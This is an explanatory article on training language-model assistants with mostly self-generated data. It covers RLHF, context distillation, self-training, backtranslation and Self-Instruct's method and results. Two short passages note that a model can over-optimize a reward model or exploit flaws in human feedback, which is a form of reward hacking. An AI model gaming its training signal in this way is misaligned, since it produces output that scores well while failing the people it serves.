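# Bootstrapping assistant behavior from minimal human supervision

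## How a language model becomes an assistant, and what people normally supply

Bootstrapping assistant behavior means turning a language model into an assistant with training data that the model mostly produces itself. People supply a small amount of material, such as a few hundred example tasks or a page of written principles. The model then writes more tasks, answers them, or grades the answers. Researchers have developed such methods since 2022, largely because making an assistant the usual way takes a great deal of human writing and rating.

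### From continuing text to answering

An assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, much of it from the web. A base model can contain a lot of knowledge and still fail to answer a plain request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT family of assistants, compares two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training, began its reply with "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw."

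GPT-3 did what its training rewards. A web page that contains one such request may well be a list of exercises, so more exercises are a sensible continuation. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were on a random web page. This kind of failure doesn't mean that the model lacks the knowledge. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the technical paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for. The completion they printed was four multiple-choice options, but GPT-3 answered the question properly about half the time.

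### Instruction tuning and human feedback

The simplest remedy is to continue training the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Researchers call this instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict text, but the text is now always a response to a request. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the responses, called demonstrations. They also had to write most of the early prompts, because the project needed instructions to start with and customers seldom sent any to the ordinary GPT-3.

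A demonstration contains an example of what to do and nothing about what to avoid. Comparisons add that. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which breaks down into pairs. Each pair carries a preference label, a judgment that one response is better than the other. The researchers then trained a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training minimizes

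$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore acts as a prediction about people. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that a contractor picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this score as a training signal. The model from the instruction-tuning stage receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximize is, on average,

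$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. The reward model is only an approximation of the contractors, and a model that optimizes it too hard can end up with text that scores well and that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into this stage, since RLHF alone lowered scores on several academic benchmarks.

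The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. Both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a model). The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Another group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

All this took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation for the largest model, against 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. OpenAI took this as a reason to think that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The methods in this field rest on that idea. If a base model already contains most of what an assistant needs, then human data mainly picks out one way of behaving among many, and much less of it might be enough. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) take the argument furthest in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language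 Models*. They hold that pretrained models already represent concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so later training need only elicit them. The small amount of computation does not prove this hypothesis, but the cases test it.

### What InstructGPT's human data amounted to

A common figure for InstructGPT is 77,000 annotations. It comes from Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, who set it beside the fewer than 300 lines of human annotation behind their own assistant, Dromedary. The InstructGPT paper lists three training sets:

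| Training set | Prompts | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 12,725 | A written response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

These add up to 77,076, so the figure of 77,000 appears to be a count of prompts. That count both overstates and understates the human work. Contractors answered or ranked only 45,932 of the prompts, since nobody labeled the 31,144 used for reinforcement learning. But each ranked prompt produced several preference labels, because ranking four responses yields six labels and ranking nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues put the number of ranked pairs at about ten times the number of ranked prompts, which makes several hundred thousand. Later assistants used far more. Meta's Llama 2 chat models had nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million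 preference labels, according to Wen and colleagues.

These counts also leave out the people who decide what a good response is. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. During training they told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed that order for the final evaluations.

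### In-context learning

A prompt can change a model's behavior without any training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, studied prompts that contain examples of a task. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with an English word alone, the model tends to supply the French. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Brown and colleagues distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts with a single example and few-shot prompts with typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Across tasks, examples tended to help larger models more. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes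 one from pretraining.

The same method can produce a rough assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, before the user's message. Each showed a polite, accurate assistant helping a person, and the base model continued in that role. The models often avoided harmful behavior even though none of the conversations included a refusal. But prompting has limits. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

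A prompted base model may still be good enough to produce training data, and the methods in this field all use such prompts at some stage. A base model will write a ninth task after seeing eight, and it will follow a list of principles with five worked examples by answering a new question in the same way.

### Distillation and context distillation

A long prompt uses up part of the context window (the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once) and requires extra computation at every use. Dromedary's principles and examples alone take more than 1,700 tokens. A model that behaves this way with no prompt would be better, and a form of distillation can produce one.

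Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes a version in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model assigns to all the possible answers. A "temperature" setting first flattens those probabilities so that unlikely answers also influence the training. The inputs need no human labels because the larger model provides the targets. With language models, developers often train directly on the text that the stronger model writes, which is simpler.

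In context distillation the two models are the same model, once with a prompt and once without. Askell and colleagues minimized

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Here $p_0(X\mid C)$ is the original model's prediction for some text $X$ when the prompt $C$ precedes it, $p_\theta(X)$ is the new model's prediction with no prompt, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two predictions differ. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt, which may seem easier, has a different effect, as a toy example in the paper shows. A model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 will assign a high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on that list will not assign a high probability to 64 without a prompt, although it will continue the count if the prompt begins it. Similarly, fine-tuning on sample conversations raises the probability a model assigns to such conversations, while context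 distillation trains it to respond as if they were in its prompt.

Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so the copy was slightly imperfect. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) applies the idea to reasoning. The model works through a problem with instructions and a scratchpad, then trains on its own final answer with both removed. Several assistants in this field are trained in roughly this way, with a prompted model writing responses that the same model then learns to give without the prompt.

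### Why researchers wanted to replace human annotation

Cost is the obvious reason. It also affected quality, even at OpenAI, where most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each because additional labels were too expensive.

Human labels are also uneven. InstructGPT's contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some faults in the data pass into the model. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, which Ouyang and colleagues suspected was partly due to their instruction to reward humility. When Askell and colleagues had crowdworkers compare models of different sizes, the workers showed almost no preference between the 13-billion-parameter and 52-billion-parameter models. Askell and colleagues thought the workers missed a real difference in capability because they had little training and an incentive to finish quickly.

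Human-written instructions also tend to lack range. *Self-Instruct* (2023), the source of the first main case, points out that people writing them for a dataset drift toward familiar language-processing tasks, because inventing new tasks takes creativity and solving them takes expertise. The InstructGPT results suggest that this matters. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while classification and question answering, the staples of public datasets, made up about 18%. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on one such dataset, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting model 78% of the time.

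Some tasks are also too hard for the annotators. Wen and colleagues point out that a model can learn to copy mistakes in demonstrations or exploit flaws in people's feedback, and that both risks grow as tasks get more complex.

A method can address one of these reasons without addressing another. Any cheap source of data that is about as good as a contractor solves the problem of cost. The problem of difficulty requires a source that is *more* reliable than the contractor, which is a much harder standard for a model's own output to meet.

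### Instructions, responses and judgments

Training an assistant takes up to three kinds of material: instructions for it to follow, responses for it to imitate, and judgments of which responses are good. In InstructGPT, people supplied the instructions, the demonstrations and the preference labels. A model can generate any of the three, and the main methods differ in which ones the model generates. Besides Self-Instruct and Dromedary, these methods include Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), in which a model criticizes and revises its answers using written principles; Meta's Humpback (2023), which starts from existing web text; and Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), by Wen and colleagues. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes another, a safety-training method from Apple and Johns Hopkins University.

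| Case | Instructions | Responses | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Model | Model | None; simple rules filter the data |
| Dromedary | Model | Model | None |
| Constitutional AI | People and model | Model | Model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness |
| Humpback | Model | Existing web text | Model |
| ICM | Existing data | Existing data | Model |
| SIGMA | Model | Model | Model |

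Dromedary-2, a successor to Dromedary, adds model judgments based on written principles.

### Self-generated data and distilled data

"The model wrote its own training data" can describe two different situations. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 wrote instructions and responses, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service then trained GPT-3 on them. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) started from the same 175 human-written tasks, but its data came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had already been through instruction tuning and RLHF. That model produced 52,000 instructions with responses for less than $500, and Stanford CRFM used them to train LLaMA, a base model from Meta.

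Alpaca's developers needed almost no new human data, but Sun and colleagues argue that such a model inherits its teacher's dependence on human supervision. Somebody paid for the demonstrations and preference labels that shaped text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's training data. Data that a separate teacher model produces in this way is distilled. When a model learns from data or judgments it produced itself, the data is self-generated and the training is self-alignment.

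Self-alignment can still build on a lot of earlier supervision. Sun and colleagues note that Constitutional AI needs a model that has already had some RLHF, whereas Dromedary starts from a base model. Zhang and colleagues use one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, for every role in SIGMA, but it had already been through post-training (the stage that turns a base model into an assistant).

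## Self-training and backtranslation before language-model assistants

Training a model on its own output is much older than language-model assistants. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a simple machine that learns to detect an unknown recurring pattern. The machine converges to the best possible detector if a teacher tells it when the pattern has occurred. Scudder also considered a machine that learns from its own decisions instead of a teacher's, a method now called self-training. This machine never quite becomes the best possible detector, but Scudder calculated that it performs almost as well in any practical case. A related technique, backtranslation, comes from machine translation.

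### The self-training loop

Self-training starts with a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. A model trains on the labeled examples and then predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, for the rest. The model's most confident predictions are added to the training set, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats until further rounds change little.

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used this loop to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words such as "plant," which can mean a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky collected 7,538 uses of "plant" and labeled only those that occurred with "life" (82 uses) or "manufacturing" (106 uses), about 2% of the total. The algorithm then looked for other words that separated the two groups. It found "animal" near the living plants and "equipment" and "employee" near the factories, which allowed it to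 label more sentences and find more clues. It also relied on words rarely changing meaning within one document.

Self-training with the rule about documents averaged 96.5% accuracy across 12 ambiguous words. Without the rule, it averaged 95.5% at best, while a classifier of the same kind trained on hand-labeled examples, also without the rule, reached 96.1%.

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used self-training on a much larger scale in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. ImageNet is a standard benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The researchers trained a "teacher" network on the labeled photographs and used another 300 million images as unlabeled data. They kept only images that a network classified with confidence above 0.3, and the teacher supplied the pseudo-labels. A larger "student" network trained on both sets and then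 became the teacher for the next round. After three rounds, accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 85.5% for the same architecture without self-training.

### Why errors grow, and why noise helps

A wrong pseudo-label looks just like a correct one once it is in the training set. The next model learns the mistake, becomes more confident in it, and may then repeat it on similar examples. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this overfitting to a model's own errors "confirmation bias". On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, plain pseudo-labeling with 4,000 labeled images had an error rate of 11.40%. The error fell to 7.16% when they trained on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

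With only 500 labels, blending still left an error rate of 32.10%, so Arazo and colleagues also required every training batch to contain a minimum number of images with true labels. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer. This is a concern for any method that starts from a few hundred human-written examples.

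The choice of examples matters too. When Yarowsky used a single seed word for each meaning of "sake" (benefit or drink), accuracy was 59.6%, lower than the 82.8% from always guessing the more common meaning. Seeds from dictionary definitions raised accuracy to 95.8%. The algorithm could undo some mistakes, because an example lost its label if the model's confidence later fell below a threshold. But a strong misleading clue could still keep examples mislabeled, so Yarowsky also varied the threshold at random and widened the stretch of text the algorithm considered.

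It is not obvious why self-training should help at all, since the model receives no new information about the right answers. He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, put the problem mathematically. Suppose a model with parameters $\theta^*$ samples an output $y$ for each input $x$, and then trains on those outputs. At the start of training,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)} \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*} = 0.$$

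The left side is the average direction in which training would push the parameters. It is zero because the model produces each output with the probability it already assigns to that output, so training should leave the model unchanged on average.

In practice, a translation model improved when trained on its own output. Junxian He and colleagues trained an English-to-German model on 100,000 sentence pairs, had it translate 3.8 million more English sentences, trained it on those translations, and then retrained it on the real pairs. Its score rose from 15.6 to 17.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Most of the gain came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout is off when the model writes its translations and on when it learns to reproduce them, which makes them harder to reproduce. Without dropout during training on the model's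 own translations, the final score was only 16.3. Some of the remaining gain came from beam search, which looks for a high-probability translation instead of sampling one at random. With neither dropout nor beam search, the model scored 15.5 before its final training on real pairs, about the same as its original score, as the equation predicts.

Noise helps because it pushes the model to give similar answers to similar inputs. He and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on 250 sums of two numbers below 100. If the model was wrong about one sum but right about its neighbors, self-training tended to pull the wrong answer toward the correct ones. But some good answers also got worse because their neighbors were bad. After a final round of training on the real sums, the average error was 7.6 for the original model, 6.2 with self-training, and 4.5 when the researchers also swapped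 the order of the two numbers as noise.

The ImageNet results fit this explanation. In Xie and colleagues' method, the teacher labeled clean photographs and the student had to match those labels on distorted ones. In one experiment, self-training with noise raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%, but only to 84.3% when they removed the noise from the unlabeled images.

Filtering keeps doubtful labels out of the training set, but how much it helps depends on the rest of the procedure. When He and colleagues trained on real and machine-made pairs together, starting with the most confident translations raised the score from 18.8 to 20.0 BLEU. When they trained on the machine-made pairs first and the real ones afterward, filtering made almost no difference (21.6 with it, 21.8 without). Training on the real pairs last may have corrected many of the errors that a filter would have removed.

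### Backtranslation and BLEU

A translation system learns from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with human translations. Such text is scarce compared with ordinary writing in one language. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million English–German pairs and 160 million German sentences with no translation. To improve an English-to-German system, they first trained a German-to-English system and used it to translate 3.6 million of the German sentences. They then mixed the resulting pairs with the real ones. In the new pairs, the machine's English was the input and the human-written German was the output.

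On a test set of 2015 news articles, the score rose from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU. Adding German sentences with an empty input gave only 23.2, so the machine-written English helped even though it was imperfect.

BLEU compares a system's output with a human reference translation. For $n$ from 1 to 4, let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, with repeated sequences counting no more often than they occur there. If the output has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, then

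$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\big(1, e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The middle factor penalizes outputs that are too short. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, but a single sentence shows how it works. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, give a system's German translation of "As the Reverend Martin Luther King Jr. said fifty years ago." The system began with "Wie der Reverend Martin Luther King," while the human translator began with "Wie Pastor Martin Luther King," and the rest was identical. Ignoring punctuation, 9 of the output's 11 words match, along with 7 of 10 two-word sequences, 6 of 9 three-word sequences and 5 of 8 four-word sequences. The score is about 70, although the translation is perfectly good. BLEU rewards similar wording, so it can detect an average improvement over thousands of sentences but is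 unreliable for any one of them.

### Noise in the output and noise in the input

Unlike self-training, backtranslation trains a system to produce human-written text from machine-generated input. Suppose the collected German text includes "Der Zug fährt heute nicht" (the train isn't running today). A weak German-to-English system might translate it word for word as "The train drives today not." Backtranslation then trains the English-to-German system to translate this clumsy English into the original, correct German.

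Self-training would start from an English sentence, such as "The train isn't running today." A weak English-to-German system might translate it as "Der Zug rennt heute nicht," which wrongly uses the verb for running on foot. That translation would become the training target, so the system would learn to repeat the mistake.

In self-training, the model learns to produce output that contains the machine's errors. Backtranslation confines those errors to the input, so the model learns to produce human writing. Sennrich and colleagues expected this to make backtranslation more robust to errors, and one of their experiments supports the idea. When they used reverse systems that differed by 6 BLEU, a large gap, the final English-to-German systems differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 BLEU. The extra German also made the output more natural. Of the new compounds and other words that the system assembled from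 smaller pieces, 82.5% were natural German, up from 74.9%.

Backtranslation trains on clean outputs, but it is not always the better choice. In the experiment with 100,000 pairs, He and colleagues got 20.5 BLEU from backtranslation and 21.4 from self-training with added noise, which included dropping and shuffling words in the input. Self-training needs text in the source language, while backtranslation needs text in the target language. From English to Nepali, both methods scored 6.5 BLEU overall, but self-training did better on sentences first written in English, and backtranslation did better on those first written in Nepali.

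### Tagged backtranslation and translation without pairs

Errors in the input can still do harm, because machine translations are often too literal and a system that trains on many of them can learn to translate word for word. Earlier researchers had found that backtranslation worked better when they deleted and shuffled words in the machine-written sentences, which they attributed to the added variety. Caswell and colleagues suspected that these changes helped only by marking the sentences as machine-written. They tested this by leaving the sentences intact and putting a special token, or tag, at the start of each one.

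Tagging the sentences worked at least as well as damaging them. In English-to-German tests, tagging gave an average of 34.8 BLEU, against 34.7 for damaged sentences and 33.1 for ordinary backtranslation. The gap between tagged and ordinary backtranslation was larger for English to French, where 41 million real pairs were available. Ordinary backtranslation lowered the score from 32.8 to 29.2, while tagged backtranslation raised it to 34.1. Caswell and colleagues ran each French setup only once and suspected that their settings were not ideal, so the French figures are less certain than the German ones.

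They also added the tag to ordinary test sentences. The English-to-German system then scored 2.9 BLEU lower and copied more English words into its German, much as the machine-made training pairs did. It had apparently learned two styles of translation, and leaving out the tag selected the better one. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) offers another interpretation, in which the tag marks pairs whose target side is original writing. The target side of ordinary parallel text is often a translation, and translated text has a distinct style.

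Backtranslation can work without any paired sentences. Unsupervised translation uses two systems, one for each direction, which start from a rough guess about how the languages correspond. Each translates human-written text from its source language, and the other learns to turn that translation back into the original. As the systems improve, so do the training inputs they create. The results were good but still behind those of systems with paired data. On English to Romanian, one unsupervised system had a published score of 33.3 BLEU, while Caswell and colleagues' system, which had 600,000 real pairs, scored 39.2 under the same scoring procedure. That system scored 33.4 with a different standard script, so BLEU figures from different papers may not be comparable.

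### Where assistants differ

Self-Instruct is a form of self-training, and Humpback is a form of backtranslation in which a model writes instructions for existing web pages. But the older systems each had one task and a ready supply of inputs. Yarowsky had thousands of sentences containing "plant," and Xie and colleagues had 300 million photographs. An assistant has to handle almost any request, and a base model doesn't come with a collection of requests. The model can write the requests itself, but then its gaps affect the requests as well as the answers. For example, if it never writes a request about taxes, filtering its answers will not reveal the omission.

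Confidence is also harder to use as a filter for open-ended responses. An image classifier's confidence is a reasonable guide to whether its label is right, because a photograph either shows a dragonfly or doesn't. But a request for a poem has countless good answers, each with a tiny probability, and a dull answer may well be more probable than a good one. The poem also can't be scored against a single reference text, as a translation can with BLEU.

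Backtranslation faces a similar difficulty. A German sentence has a limited range of English translations, but a web page about bread could answer a dozen different requests, or none. Web pages are also less reliable as training targets, since many human-written pages would make bad assistant responses, while human-written German is usually good German.

Assistants built from a few examples also have less real data to correct errors with. He and colleagues finished each round with 100,000 human translations, whereas Self-Instruct began with 175 human-written tasks. The assistant methods instead have a pretrained model that can follow a prompt. The zero-gradient argument assumes that a model sees the same input when it writes an answer and when it trains on that answer. In context distillation, the prompt is present only while the model writes, so the assumption no longer holds and the model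 can learn from its own text even without added noise.

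## Self-Instruct: GPT-3 trained on instructions it wrote itself

Yizhong Wang and colleagues first posted *Self-Instruct* in December 2022. They had GPT-3 expand 175 human-written tasks to more than 52,000, then trained it on the results. The trained model performed almost as well as an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations.

### Writing the instructions

The researchers and their labmates wrote the 175 seed tasks. Each task had an instruction and one worked example, called an instance, which consists of a correct output and sometimes an input. For example, "Sort the given list ascendingly" needs a list as input, while "Which exercises are best for reducing belly fat at home?" needs no input.

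To get new instructions, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that began "Come up with a series of tasks:", listed eight numbered instructions, and ended with "Task 9:". GPT-3 then wrote a ninth task and could continue up to a fifteenth. Two of the eight examples came from GPT-3's earlier output, to add variety. The other six were human-written seed tasks, which presumably kept the list from drifting too far from what people had in mind.

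### Writing the inputs and outputs

GPT-3 then wrote instances for each new instruction. Writing the input first and then the answer produced lopsided data for classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any. A model trained on such examples could learn to answer "correct" without using the sentence. For classification tasks, the researchers therefore had GPT-3 write the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one.

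This required knowing which instructions were classification tasks. GPT-3 labeled them, using a prompt that contained 12 classification tasks and 19 other tasks from the seed set, each with its correct label. In the final data, GPT-3 had labeled 11,584 instructions as classification tasks and 40,861 as other tasks.

The prompts for writing instances also contained worked examples, and generation stopped after 300 tokens or as soon as GPT-3 began a new "Task:". The stopping rule matters because GPT-3 without instruction training often keeps writing after it answers a question.

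### ROUGE-L and the other filters

Many of GPT-3's new instructions were likely to be near-copies of old ones. An instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share. It uses their longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For texts of $m$ and $n$ words,

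$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}}{m+n}.$$

Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea" and GPT-3 proposes "Write a short poem about the ocean." Both contain the words "Write a poem about the" in that order, so the LCS is 5 words long. The instructions have 6 and 7 words, which gives a score of 10/13, or about 0.77, and the filter rejects the new instruction.

The filter does not account for meaning. "Compose some verses on the ocean" asks for much the same poem as the original instruction, but the two share only the word "the", so it scores 0.17 and would pass easily.

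Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 couldn't process, and instructions that were too long or too short. They also removed duplicate instances, identical inputs with different outputs, and outputs that merely repeated the input, but they couldn't detect wrong answers.

Finally, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to produce each output from its instruction and input. They varied the layout, sometimes leaving out labels such as "Input:", so that the model would not depend on one format. Generating the data cost about $600, and training cost $338.

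### What the data contained

The finished dataset had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. The answers were short, averaging 18.9 words.

Wang and colleagues measured variety by looking for the main verb and its object in each instruction, as in "write a story." The 20 most common verbs, each paired with its four most common objects, accounted for 14% of the dataset. That figure understates the repetition, because only about half of the instructions had this simple structure. Among those, the same pairs made up about 28%.

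One of the researchers also checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance for each:

| Question | Share answered yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Is everything valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was therefore much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. Sometimes it failed completely, as when it answered "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python code. Another time, it wrote a task about finding the job candidate with the highest salary, supplied six meaningless lists of numbers, and gave the answer as "Highest salary." The check may also have been lenient, since the researcher accepted directions for tying shoelaces that involved wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the loose end.

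### The test on existing language tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the trained model in two ways. One test used 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection of language-processing tasks with written definitions. None of the 119 tasks were in the training data, and each had 100 instances. The models were given only the definition and the input. Wang and colleagues scored each answer by its ROUGE-L similarity to a reference answer, multiplied by 100.

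| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 6.8 |
| T5-LM, a smaller base model | 11 billion | 25.7 |
| GPT-3 trained on the public T0 dataset | 175 billion | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained with Self-Instruct | 175 billion | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 175 billion | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on other Super-NaturalInstructions tasks | 175 billion | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on those tasks and Self-Instruct data | 175 billion | 51.6 |

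InstructGPT-001 is OpenAI's text-davinci-001. Wang and colleagues chose it because it was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, the method closest to their own. The self-instructed GPT-3 therefore nearly matched a model that learned from human-written answers, not the later InstructGPT models that used reinforcement learning.

GPT-3's starting score of 6.8 understates what it knew. Self-Instruct reports that the model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. Extra text lowers a ROUGE-L score sharply. If the right answer is one word and a model writes that word followed by 99 others, it scores 2/101, or about 2 out of 100. T5-LM, another base model with about a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 25.7. A good part of GPT-3's rise to 39.9 probably came from learning to give an answer and then stop.

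### The test on everyday tasks

Most tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions came from research, and many were classification tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote 252 new tasks closer to what ordinary users might want, in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of the researchers then rated the models' answers. This arrangement has obvious weaknesses, although the raters saw the answers in random order without the models' names.

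Evaluators graded each response from A (satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid). If A and B count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model gave acceptable responses 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT-001. It did far better than GPT-3 models trained on T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions data, which suggests that the wider range of tasks in its training data made up for many of the wrong answers in that data. The later InstructGPT-002 and InstructGPT-003 did better than InstructGPT-001.

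The two raters agreed fairly well about which answers were acceptable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). When the four grades were treated separately, kappa was 0.58.

The model handled familiar formats well. Its list of the pros and cons of remote work received an A. But it received a D when asked to write a ticket, or work request, for onboarding a new employee, because it instead wrote an email asking a manager to explain how the process worked.

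### More data or better answers

To see how much data was needed, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes, starting with the 175 seed tasks alone. Ratings on the 252 everyday tasks rose with more data but almost leveled off after about 16,000 instructions. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the gains leveled off after a few hundred instructions.

Self-Instruct also kept all the instructions and inputs but had InstructGPT-003 rewrite the outputs. GPT-3 trained on the new outputs did 10% better on the everyday tasks. At this point, wrong answers in the training data were limiting the model more than a shortage of tasks. But a stronger model wrote the new outputs, so this version was distillation.

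### Why flawed data still helps

GPT-3 improved a lot even though nearly half of the examples in the fine-tuning data had something wrong. The main reason seems to be that instruction tuning largely teaches the form of an answer, which can be right even when the content is wrong.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured this with a small T5 model. Before instruction tuning, 27% of its answers to classification tasks were among the permitted labels. Training on a single instance of each training task raised that to 97%, and accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%. But picking a permitted label at random would have been right 42.6% of the time, so almost all of the early gain could have come from learning which kinds of answers were allowed. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

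In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further and trained Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, on about 1,000 good responses with no instructions. In comparisons judged by a model, its answers beat those of a normally instruction-tuned version 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without this training, the base model won only 2.4% of the time.

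Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that the base model already connects requests with suitable answers. In 80.4% of cases, it gave the correct response a higher probability than a good response to a different request. Instruction tuning did not improve this figure, which was 77.4% afterward. The base model lacks a tendency to produce text that looks like a response. Hewitt and colleagues supplied some of that tendency with three handwritten rules, which gradually made ending the response more likely, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules and no further training, the model won 24.4% of comparisons.

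This helps explain Self-Instruct's results. Even an example with a wrong answer contains a request followed by a short response that ends, and training on it makes the model more likely to produce that pattern. If the model can already match most requests to the right answers, occasional mismatches do limited damage.

Faulty instructions also seem to do little harm. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) garbled instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, but left the responses intact. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on clean instructions, and 66.0% after training with every instruction garbled.

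A model may also need little information to become an assistant. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that could get a given score on a task with access to a model's weights. The program's length includes any training examples or prompts stored inside it. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. A dataset of 52,000 examples could contain that much useful information even with many errors. However, getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes.

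The 10% gain from rewritten outputs indicates that correct answers still matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reasoning. Models improved after training on model-written solutions that all ended in wrong answers, partly because many individual steps were right. But performance fell steadily as the researchers introduced more errors.

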